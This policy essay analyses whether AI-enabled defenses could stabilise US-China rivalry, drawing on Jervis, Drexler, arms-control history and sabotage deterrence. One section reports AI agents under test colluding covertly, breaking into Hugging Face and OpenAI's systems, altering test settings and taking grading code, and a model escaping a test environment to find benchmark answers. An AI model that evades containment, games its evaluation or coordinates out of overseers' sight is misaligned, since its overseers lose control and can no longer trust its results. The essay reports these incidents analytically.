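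Jervis's first question is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Whether two states race to arm depends largely on how much one must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on attack. How dangerous a crisis is depends on whether a state does better by striking first. In 1914 European governments believed that whoever moved first would win quickly. But trenches and machine guns favored the defender, and Jervis thinks that if governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

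Jervis also asked whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He was less pessimistic than the Spanish statesman who said, at the disarmament talks between the wars, that a weapon's type depended on "which end of it you are looking at". A fort cannot be used to invade a neighbor, while heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through forts. If states can see the difference, peaceful ones can recognize each other by what they buy, and an aggressor's purchases give warning.

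Some weapons are still hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles can't be used until enemy planes come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected German forts on the French border to change the foreign policies of Central European countries, because France would no longer be able to enter Germany.

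The two questions give four situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell them apart | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| States can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

### Where the atomic monopoly fits

The atomic monopoly came close to the doubly dangerous case. There was no adequate defense against the bomb, and the same bombs that the United States kept to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe could be used to start a war. The small number of bombs and the strength of the Soviet army both helped restrain the Americans.

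Jervis considered the later nuclear standoff much safer. Defense was still impossible, but each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had a reason to start one. Security was also cheap, with the United States spending less than 1% of its national product in the 1970s on deterring a direct attack. But this kind of safety requires two arsenals, so between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union could best obtain it by building its own bomb.

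Jervis also argued that a state too strong for anyone to hurt can exploit others, which leads them to arm themselves. He preferred a situation in which a state could survive being cheated but would still lose a great deal if cooperation broke down. An AI leader that protected only itself could survive being cheated, but it would not lose much if cooperation broke down.

The security dilemma applies to states that would leave each other alone if they felt safe. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise when he realized that Jervis did not think it had caused the Cold War. If a rival wants territory or influence that the leader is protecting, a good defense may stop the rival from attacking but will not make it content.

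### Drexler's payoff table

Drexler's 2019 report on AI services left open whether powerful governments would see enough shared interest to build defenses together. In a later essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, he applies Jervis's analysis to rival states and argues that AI could move them from the doubly dangerous situation toward the doubly stable one. Better verification would show which forces were defensive, and AI-designed defenses would protect their owners without threatening anyone. He illustrates the choice with invented payoffs:

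| | Rival seeks joint defense | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| State seeks joint defense | +95 for each | −100 for the state, +100 for the rival |
| State seeks domination | +100 for the state, −100 for the rival | About ±100 for each |

Drexler thinks that informed governments with confidence in each other would choose joint defense. Governments today do not consider it because they assume it is technically impossible. Since no state accepts subordination, an arms race looks like the only realistic option.

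Under Drexler's numbers, a state would have reason to seek domination even if it believed the defense would work. If the rival chooses joint defense, the state gets 95 by joining in and 100 by dominating. If the rival seeks domination, the state gets −100 by cooperating and an average of 0 from a race with even odds. Seeking domination gives the better result in both cases, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side has a reason to betray the other although both would gain from cooperating. Drexler accepts that governments would need confidence-building measures. He also concedes that the five-point difference reflects only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

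Verification can change the result. Suppose each side has a chance *d* of detecting a bid for domination in time to turn it into an even race, worth 0 to both. If a state puts the chance that its rival will cooperate at *p*, it should cooperate when:

p > (100 / 95) × (1 − d)

If *d* is 50%, the state has to be at least 53% confident in its rival. If *d* is 90%, 11% is enough. If *d* is below 5%, even complete confidence is not enough.

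These requirements rise sharply if a government doubts that joint defense will work. Suppose it thinks joint defense has only a one in four chance of working, and that failure would lead to an even race. Joint defense is then worth about 24 instead of 95. Even with a 90% chance of detecting betrayal, the government would need to be 42% confident in its rival. With a 50% chance of detection, it should never cooperate.

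The table also treats the two sides as equals. A leader that put its chance of winning a race at 80% would value the race at +60, and the follower would value it at −60. The leader would prefer the race to a joint defense worth 95 only if it were more than 97.5% sure of winning. If doubts had reduced the value of the joint defense to 24, the leader would prefer the race once it was more than 62% sure. A lead may therefore help a country build defenses while making it less willing to share them.

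Drexler answers that nobody can be that confident until late in the race, if ever. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he adds that a power that became confident of a decisive advantage might provoke a preemptive strike. If its rival had nuclear weapons, winning would then be worth much less than +100.

The "coercion" in Drexler's title means pressing a reluctant rival toward an outcome that benefits both. He favors warnings about the dangers of the race over threats of punishment. He also says that a state may be showing hostile intent if it understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it. That inference would be risky, because a rival may want mutual security but object to the order of the steps or to who builds the defense. The Soviet Union had good reasons to reject Baruch's terms whatever its intentions.

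### Defense by sheer quantity

Drexler expects AI to increase manufacturing so much that states could build far more defensive equipment than attackers could overcome. He does not assume that defense will be cheaper than offense. He calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it supposes that both sides deploy offensive and defensive systems in similar amounts.

Suppose stopping each dollar's worth of attacking weapons costs five dollars. In an open race between equals, the attacker wins. But if a verified agreement limits each side to $10 billion of attacking weapons, each can stop all of the other's weapons with $50 billion of defenses.

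Drexler's plan depends mainly on the limit on offense. Without it, a rival with similar factories could outbuild the defense at a fifth of the cost, so Drexler describes the deployment as coordinated and verified. The plan therefore requires inspection and the rival's consent, although the hope was that a real defense would make the leader less dependent on both.

He also writes that massive defenses could neutralize existing offensive weapons. For a nuclear power, those include the weapons it relies on to deter attack. Unless both sides completed their defenses at about the same time, the first to finish could attack with much less fear of retaliation.

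### Missile defense and the offer to share it

The superpowers faced this problem with missile defense. Jervis describes a "reversal of common sense" in which the weapons that protect a country's people count as offensive. Suppose a country builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads, and its rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first, 100 get through, enough to destroy the country. If the country attacks first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads on the ground, the rival has 100 left to fire and only 10 get through. The shield is much more useful to a country that starts the war.

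Soviet leaders did not accept this reasoning at first. When President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary proposed limits on missile defenses in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, could not see what was wrong with defending people. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. Some arms controllers who opposed shields for cities were willing to protect missile fields, because a country whose missiles survive an attack can retaliate, which discourages the attack.

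In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a much larger shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. He admitted in the same speech that defenses combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive, and he later offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. At their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told him that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. Gorbachev wanted to confine the program to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without agreeing to the sweeping nuclear cuts they had discussed.

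A Chinese official could make Gorbachev's point about AI today. The United States will not let Chinese companies buy its best chips, so a promise to share its best defenses would be hard to believe. But the AI leader has one advantage over Reagan, who offered to share a defense that nobody had built. It could hand over a finished software patch that Chinese engineers could test the same day.

Even a limited defense can alarm a rival. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from countries such as North Korea and Iran. Its few dozen interceptors could not have stopped a Russian attack, but in 2018 Vladimir Putin cited the American withdrawal when he presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defenses.

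### Surveillance that finds too much

Monitoring can reassure both sides by counting their weapons, as when satellites photograph missile silos to help verify a treaty. But it can frighten them when it reveals where to strike. A system that continuously tracked submarines and mobile missiles would let its owner destroy the weapons that a rival keeps for retaliation.

Pruet and colleagues worry most about submarines, which three NATO countries and Russia rely on for their nuclear deterrents. They imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. Navies would then face advances by 2040 that would otherwise have taken a century, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had first deployed. AI might find materials for more sensitive magnetic detectors or combine many weak signals. No breakthrough of this kind is publicly known.

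Jervis suggested that a peaceful state could give up anti-submarine research to reassure its rival, but he saw two difficulties. A state needs some of that research to learn whether its own submarines are safe, and it may also need to hunt submarines that attack its merchant ships. AI adds a third difficulty, because much of the research could take place inside a data center, where a rival would have trouble observing it.

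A rival's response also depends on how suddenly an advantage arrives. According to Pruet and colleagues, a state that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits come gradually, because it would lose more by fighting than by waiting. Attacking first becomes more attractive if a sudden advance seems likely to give the leader a decisive advantage. A surveillance service that improves overnight could therefore be more dangerous than one that improves just as much over ten years.

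*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, warns that AI may find ways around the current American deterrent faster than engineers can modify submarines and missiles. It suggests that preparing a wide variety of ways to strike back may be safer than trying to repair the existing ones, but acknowledges that this could lead to a destabilizing arms race. A rival would see the United States acquiring several new means of attack and could not reliably tell whether they were only for retaliation.

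### Flaws, patches and proofs

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that one AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another, so these problems with missiles and submarines do not settle the matter for software. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that AI gives attackers the advantage and nine that it favors defenders.

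Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws, and partial repairs help less than one might expect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, its developers fix 90, and an attacker has independently found five of the original 100 at random. There is still a 42% chance that the attacker has found at least one unfixed flaw. If the developers fix 99, the chance falls to 5%.

Mathematical proof is attractive because it can cover every input of a given size. Ordinary automated testing, called fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, but it cannot try them all. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many other programs use. Claude also found bugs that people had missed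 for years. Experts had previously needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes more work than any person could read, but a program far simpler than Claude can check every step. This is a great advantage for a security regime, because China could run the checker on its own computers without having to trust Claude or Anthropic.

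The proofs show that the code will not crash or misuse memory under certain conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover specific entry points into each library, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip, a design that few servers use. They do not stop an intruder who has stolen a password.

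A leader could also use the same tools selfishly. If it hardened its own networks and kept a list of flaws in its rival's, it could attack without much fear of a similar reply, much as if it had a missile shield. If it instead published repairs for software that both countries use, it would protect its rival too and give up its own chance to exploit those flaws. Intelligence agencies often object for that reason. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to report to developers and which to keep for spying.

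### What happened to cyberattacks in 2026

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less useful for attack while keeping its other skills. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

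The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over Kimi K3, probably because much of the skill comes from general programming ability, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview. Moonshot's restraint also had little effect on what attackers could obtain, since by Moonshot's own count a free model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the tasks. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at showing defenders which ones are serious.

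Attackers soon made heavy use of such models. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that many of the attackers were using tools that security teams had designed to test their own defenses. The attackers did not change what the tools did, and ran them with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

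But the NCSC also found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left organizations that neglected basic security with less room for error. According to CyberScoop, the agency believed that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

This finding is encouraging about defensive technology but less so about policy, because many organizations have not adopted the measures that exist. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The finding also covers only the attackers of autumn 2026, who mostly used cheap models, so it provides little evidence of how well the same precautions would work against a major state with the best model.

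### Biology

States have more interests in common on disease. A pathogen that spreads easily would probably reach the attacker's own people, so a government has less reason to use one than a terrorist group that does not care about that risk. In late 2025 Generous and colleagues saw early signs that AI could help small groups create pandemic pathogens, but no signs yet that such groups could threaten a nation's survival.

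The attacker still has a large time advantage. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but regulators did not authorize any of the major Western vaccines until that December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time, and AI that only speeds up design would not shorten them much. Better masks and cleaner indoor air could help earlier, because they work against unidentified pathogens. Governments have rarely spent much on threats that might never appear, so Generous and colleagues doubt they will pay for enough protection in advance.

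Drexler would rather stop the pathogen before anyone makes it. He suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere, watching the machines and companies that make DNA to order, and intervene when someone tries to produce a dangerous organism. Many companies already check their orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but watching every machine would be far more intrusive. Drexler acknowledges that such power to intervene suggests "dystopian prospects". Foreign governments would also worry about who saw their laboratories' research.

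Defensive biology can hide an offensive program too. A state that had secretly vaccinated its soldiers against a new pathogen could release the pathogen with less risk to them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows countries to keep small amounts of dangerous agents for protective purposes, and the Soviet Union later ran much of its illegal weapons program through an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. Sharing a vaccine and the data behind it would make a defensive purpose much easier to believe.

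### When the defender's own systems attack

Nuclear weapons can explode by accident, but unlike AI agents, they cannot choose targets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

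The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said that on 19 July five of them built on the others' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved its private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

This also applies to companies outside the United States. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online.

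Drexler's case for AI services rests partly on giving each system a defined task. The OpenAI agents had a defined task, but it did not keep them within bounds. Drexler also argues that individual systems need not be trustworthy if people use a variety of them to check each other. The July incident only partially tests this idea, because all the agents came from one company. It does show that having many systems gives little protection if they can cooperate secretly.

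Good cyber defense requires skills and access that make such failures worse. An agent that protects a power grid has to know how intruders work, and it may have permission to change how the grid runs. If an American agent with these abilities broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was seeing an accident or an attack that Washington could later call an accident. Generous and colleagues also warn that a powerful AI outside human control might be impossible to deter with threats.

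How much freedom a defensive AI service has is as important as its purpose. An agent that pursues intruders across the internet has many opportunities to do harm, even if its owner wants only to defend, while a system that works offline and produces a proof for others to check has few.

### Which services reassure a rival

A service is most reassuring if the rival can check it, gains the same protection from it, and keeps its ability to retaliate. The main candidates compare as follows:

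| Service | What the rival gains | What the rival may fear | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs for shared software | The same protection, which it can check itself | Very little | Reassures |
| Patches for shared software | The same protection | Flaws that the leader found and kept secret | Mostly reassures |
| Monitoring of gene synthesis | Protection from terrorists and accidents | Exposure of its research | Reassures if both sides run it |
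| Hardening of the leader's networks only | Nothing | Cyberattacks that it cannot answer in kind | Alarms |
| Agents that pursue intruders abroad | Little | An attack, deliberate or not | Alarms |
| Missile shields and submarine tracking | Nothing, unless it has them too | Loss of its nuclear deterrent | Alarms most |

Drexler's doubly stable world looks most attainable for the software that everyone shares and least attainable for nuclear weapons, where a successful defense would remove the threat of retaliation that has kept the great powers from attacking each other. A leader that wanted to reassure its rival could start with software and promise to stay away from submarines and missile shields, but it would need a way to prove that it was keeping the promise.

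The reassuring services also give the leader little to bargain with. Once China has a patch or a proof, the United States cannot take it back. Nor can the United States easily withhold a patch for public code from China while giving it to everyone else. A service that the leader runs and can switch off would give it more influence, but a rival would be foolish to depend on one.

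## Putting defenses in place before rivals catch up

A leader has to get its defensive services working before its rival has equally good AI. In August 1949 the United States had one such defense, patrol flights whose filters caught radioactive dust from the first Soviet test. The patrols had taken about two years to set up, and they were just as useful after the Soviet Union had the bomb because they did not depend on an American lead.

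### The entrenchment test

A service is entrenched if it would still work against a rival with equal AI. A proof that a program cannot misuse memory is entrenched because even a better model cannot find an error that the proof rules out, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. An installed patch is also entrenched, but only for the flaw it repairs. The right to inspect a data center is entrenched because it comes from an agreement.

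An AI guard that catches intruders only because it is more capable than they are will fail once the rival catches up. A guard may keep working after that point if the defender can run many more copies of it. Chip controls fail once the rival can make enough good chips of its own. Defenses that will eventually fail can still give the leader more time, but the leader has to keep renewing them.

A rival could take the lead, so a stricter version of the test is whether the service would work against a rival with better AI. Proofs and inspection rights could pass this version too, so a leader unsure of its position has a reason to prefer them.

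### Three kinds of service and how long they take

A state can deploy some services at home without asking anyone, such as repairs to its power grid. It can offer others to everyone, such as patches and proofs for shared software. The rest, such as data center inspections and a common count of chips, need the rival's consent. The durations below are rough estimates based on precedents.

| Step | At home: repairing power and government networks | For everyone: patches and proofs for shared software | With the rival's consent: checking data centers |
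|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Months for visits and interviews, 18 months to four years for chips that meter themselves |
| Test | Weeks | Days to weeks | A year or more of joint trials |
| Deploy | Months to years | Days to publish, months for users to install | Months for visits, about four years for new chips |
| Agree | Nothing, or most of a year for a new law | Nothing | Months for a hotline, one year to more than ten for limits |

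AI has mainly shortened the time it takes to build defenses, as the Firefox fixes made with Mythos Preview showed. But a patch protects only the people who install it. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers.

Agreements have been much slower. Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, the IAEA began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970. That took almost 24 years, about forty times as long as a seven-month lead. American and Russian officials later negotiated New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in about a year, but they had four decades of earlier treaties to build on.

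Only the steps that need the new model have to be completed during the lead. Governments can negotiate definitions, train inspectors and test seals before that model exists, just as the Air Force prepared its patrols before the Soviets had a bomb to detect.

### Spending a seven-month lead

A leader may not want to use a new model immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause but argues that AI companies need to slow down. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

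Suppose the lead is seven months, or 213 days, and the leader leaves its new model idle for the whole waiting period of 60 to 90 days while it runs safety tests. That leaves 123 to 153 days. If the leader then spends six weeks repairing the most important shared software and three months getting people to install the repairs, it needs 133 days. It would finish 20 days before rivals catch up if the wait is 60 days, and 10 days after they catch up if the wait is 90 days, so neither schedule leaves time to negotiate a treaty.

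Amodei's proposal, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is narrower than this. It would forbid using a much more capable model to improve future models during the wait. The leader could still use the model to repair software from the first day, but would later make slower progress toward the next models.

Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, models how AI research might speed up. In its model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has promised to try, would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

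The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. It is fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. If the leader waited 60 days with each new model while the follower kept to its own schedule, the 126-day total delay would cut a seven-month lead to under three months.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He thought coordination could gain that time without giving up the American lead. Gould and Bostock calculate that his proposed waiting period would gain much less than a year. It would preserve the lead only if Chinese developers accepted a similar delay or fell further behind for other reasons.

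Chip controls are the main tool for making them fall further behind. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. The time available also changes if either side speeds up its research or the model leaks:

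| What happens | Lead | Left after a wait of two to three months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 7 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Only the leader's research speeds up, to three times its old pace | 21 months | 18 to 19 months |
| Only the follower's research speeds up, to twice its old pace | 3.5 months | 0.5 to 1.5 months |
| The follower steals the model after two months | 2 months | None |
| Tighter chip controls work as McGuire expects | 18 to 24 months | 15 to 22 months |

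Patches that people have already installed keep working after a model is stolen, so a theft does the most damage to a leader that has left its model idle. The risk of leaks is therefore a reason to start defensive work early, even if the leader delays other uses of the model.

### How long it takes to widen a lead

McGuire wants the United States to widen its lead before it seeks an agreement to limit AI. He thinks China will not accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up. If China saw a large and growing gap, and felt threatened by American AI, it might decide that even modest limits on the United States were worth having. He also expects China would comply more reliably, for fear that the United States would use its better models to catch it cheating. Anthropic expressed a similar view in May. It hoped to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months and wrote that talks with China go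 best when the United States has a large advantage.

A lead of that size would take a long time to build. Suppose China is eight months behind and tighter controls immediately halve its pace, while American progress continues as before. The backward-looking gap then grows by half a month every month, so it takes 20 months to reach 18 months and 32 months to reach 24. Even if Chinese progress stopped, the gap would take 16 months to reach 24. The forward-looking gap would grow faster, doubling to 16 months as soon as China slowed down and reaching 24 months eight months later.

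This is optimistic about the controls, since Chinese developers could still use the chips they already have. Negotiations would begin only after the lead had widened, and could then take years. Meanwhile, the dangers both governments want to limit would keep growing. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet. If he is even roughly right, the agreement would come too late to prevent that.

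Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China anyway. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. The risk in his plan is that if China kept working during the pause, seven months of talks without a deal would use up the American lead.

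### Whether only equals make agreements

McGuire bases his strategy partly on history. He claims in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that rivals have signed strategic arms agreements only at overall parity, or after one concluded that it could not win. SALT II, START and New START gave both sides the same limits on missiles and bombers. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missiles, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each one, a measure on which the United States was ahead.

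McGuire's main example of an unequal deal is the INF Treaty of 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty did not cover the sea- and air-launched missiles in which the Americans led. McGuire argues that Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had decided the Soviet Union could not afford to continue the arms race. But the country kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not put its survival at risk. This suggests that a state may accept an inferior position in one kind of weapon if it remains secure overall.

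The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits the claim less well. McGuire points out that it put the same limits on both sides after each had tested many weapons. But the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union that year. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the Soviet Union later caught up.

Arms agreements among more than two countries have been openly unequal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have. Japan accepted partly because the Americans promised not to build new fortifications in the western Pacific. Resentment of the ratio grew in the Japanese navy, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Some countries that gave up the option of building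 a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, received American protection in return.

Unequal powers might be able to share the same limit. In *The 700 Club*, a proposal from November, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already under that number, so none would have to cut anything, and satellites can count most of the weapons. The pledge would not stop China from building more warheads, and Lewis presents it mainly as a way to gain time for talks.

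An equal ceiling on AI chips would stop the United States from expanding its stock years before it stopped China, because the United States is much closer to any ceiling that would matter. China could use those years to catch up. American negotiators would probably want a ceiling that also limited the growth of China's chip stock, which Beijing would see as a way to keep it in second place.

The history suggests that a weaker state will sign an agreement if the deal leaves it secure and at least one other condition holds: it can still catch up, it receives something valuable, or it expects worse terms later. McGuire's strategy relies on China expecting worse terms later. Mahmood uses the same history to argue against that strategy, since a lead of up to two years would move the two countries further from the equality that made most earlier agreements possible.

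### Why China rejects second place

Chinese strategists know this history too. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military thinkers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the country's decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how Washington and Moscow gradually built nuclear cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied.

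Beijing also treats limits on AI as inseparable from limits on chips. At the only official AI safety talks under Biden, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats, who complained about export controls. McGuire takes this as evidence that China wanted technology more than safety. But a country that thinks the controls are meant to keep it behind has good reason to raise them before agreeing to anything else.

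NIPP (2026), an American institute skeptical of AI arms control, suspects that China would use an agreement to slow everyone else while trying to speed up. It also argues that counting and capping make little sense for a general-purpose technology. The suspicion about China is reasonable, and only good verification would answer it. But the same suspicion applies to any follower, and Soviet officials could have said something similar about a leader that kept making bombs during negotiations.

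### Bargaining now

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not sign an agreement to slow AI if the terms leave it permanently behind. They therefore argue that the United States should offer a mutual deal and be ready to throttle trade with China if it refuses.

Salib and McGuire would both pressure China, but for different purposes. McGuire wants to widen the technical gap until China accepts less favorable terms. Salib wants to make racing expensive, so that China prefers a deal that binds both countries. A trade threat could also take effect sooner than a plan that needs 20 months or more to widen the lead.

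The main difficulty with the threat is that China can retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many American factories need, and the two governments eventually settled for a truce. That truce now runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and a new trade threat would put it at risk. Carrying out the threat would also be expensive for American farmers and companies, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would keep it up for long.

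A mutual deal would require sacrifices from the United States as well. If both sides slowed down equally, the American lead would remain, and China would have the same objection as before. If the deal let China catch up, McGuire's supporters would oppose it in Washington. One compromise is to limit the most dangerous kinds of development, such as AI research with little human involvement, and let both sides compete in everything else.

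Others would start much smaller. In July, the Carnegie Endowment proposed "AI safety in parallel", with modest goals. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical practices on subjects such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI systems, with export controls off the agenda. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September talks to go further and look for ways to slow down together. Exchanging practices takes months rather than years, does not require anyone to fall behind, and puts no limit on what either side builds.

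### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The results so far are closest to these smaller proposals. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. In its account of the meeting, China added that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that none of these measures limits AI development or includes verification or enforcement. She calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely.

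The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond their countries' 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be very hard to verify, because a person who approves every AI recommendation in two seconds would still count as involved. The dispute over chips remained unresolved, and the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

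An incident channel passes the entrenchment test because it works the same way whoever is ahead. The two governments agreed in May to start talking about AI and had agreed on the channel by September. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, needed the fright of the Cuban Missile Crisis to set up their hotline, which they did within nine months, in 1963. McGuire thinks China is less willing to compromise because it hasn't had a similar experience. But the quick agreement on a channel suggests that the two governments can act without such a crisis when neither has to give up an advantage.

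### A rival that expects to be locked out

A rival may see a plan to entrench a lead as a plan to keep it weak forever. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that such a rival would sabotage the leader's AI project. It might begin by spying, then tamper with training data or the software that runs the chips. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data center. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could discourage every country from trying to dominate the others with AI.

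In the 1940s, the country in the lead was the one that considered attacking. In early 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Some American officials still favored preventive war in 1950, a year after the Soviet test, but Truman publicly rejected it. The Soviet Union could not have destroyed the United States' ability to make atomic weapons, because its bombers could not reach the plants in Tennessee and Washington State and return home.

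A follower in AI can attack the leader's data centers through a network or a bribed employee. It may also be able to hide the attack, since large training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. China has its own reason to take such attacks seriously because, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States considered crippling the Chinese nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China's first test.

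Sabotage becomes attractive to the rival when:

chance of being locked out × loss from being locked out × chance that sabotage works > cost of sabotage

Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were locked out, and secret sabotage has a 50% chance of working and an expected loss of 10, including the risk of retaliation. The rival gains from sabotage if it thinks the chance of being locked out is above 20%. If a missile strike has a 90% chance of working and would bring a loss of 60, that threshold rises to 67%.

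Better security at home can make this worse. If the leader protects its data centers so well that secret sabotage works only 10% of the time, sabotage is no longer worthwhile at any chance below 100%, but the missile strike is as attractive as before. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that under Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, if AI projects became very hard to sabotage secretly, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The leader cannot avoid this problem by leaving its computers open, because it still needs to protect its model from thieves.

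The leading state also could not protect its data centers by moving them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars. The rival could see the work and act before it was finished.

Sabotage is also a poor deterrent if it stays secret. A leader that thinks a failed training run was an accident will start again. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want each side to make clear in advance what it would attack and why, but a government that does this also shows its rival what to protect.

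They also want inspections that distinguish projects aimed at dominance from data centers that only serve customers, so that a nervous rival has less reason to attack either. The leader can also make a lockout seem less likely by sharing repairs early and accepting the limits it asks of others. Announcing that it will first spend two years widening its lead would have the opposite effect, because the rival would know roughly how long it had to act.
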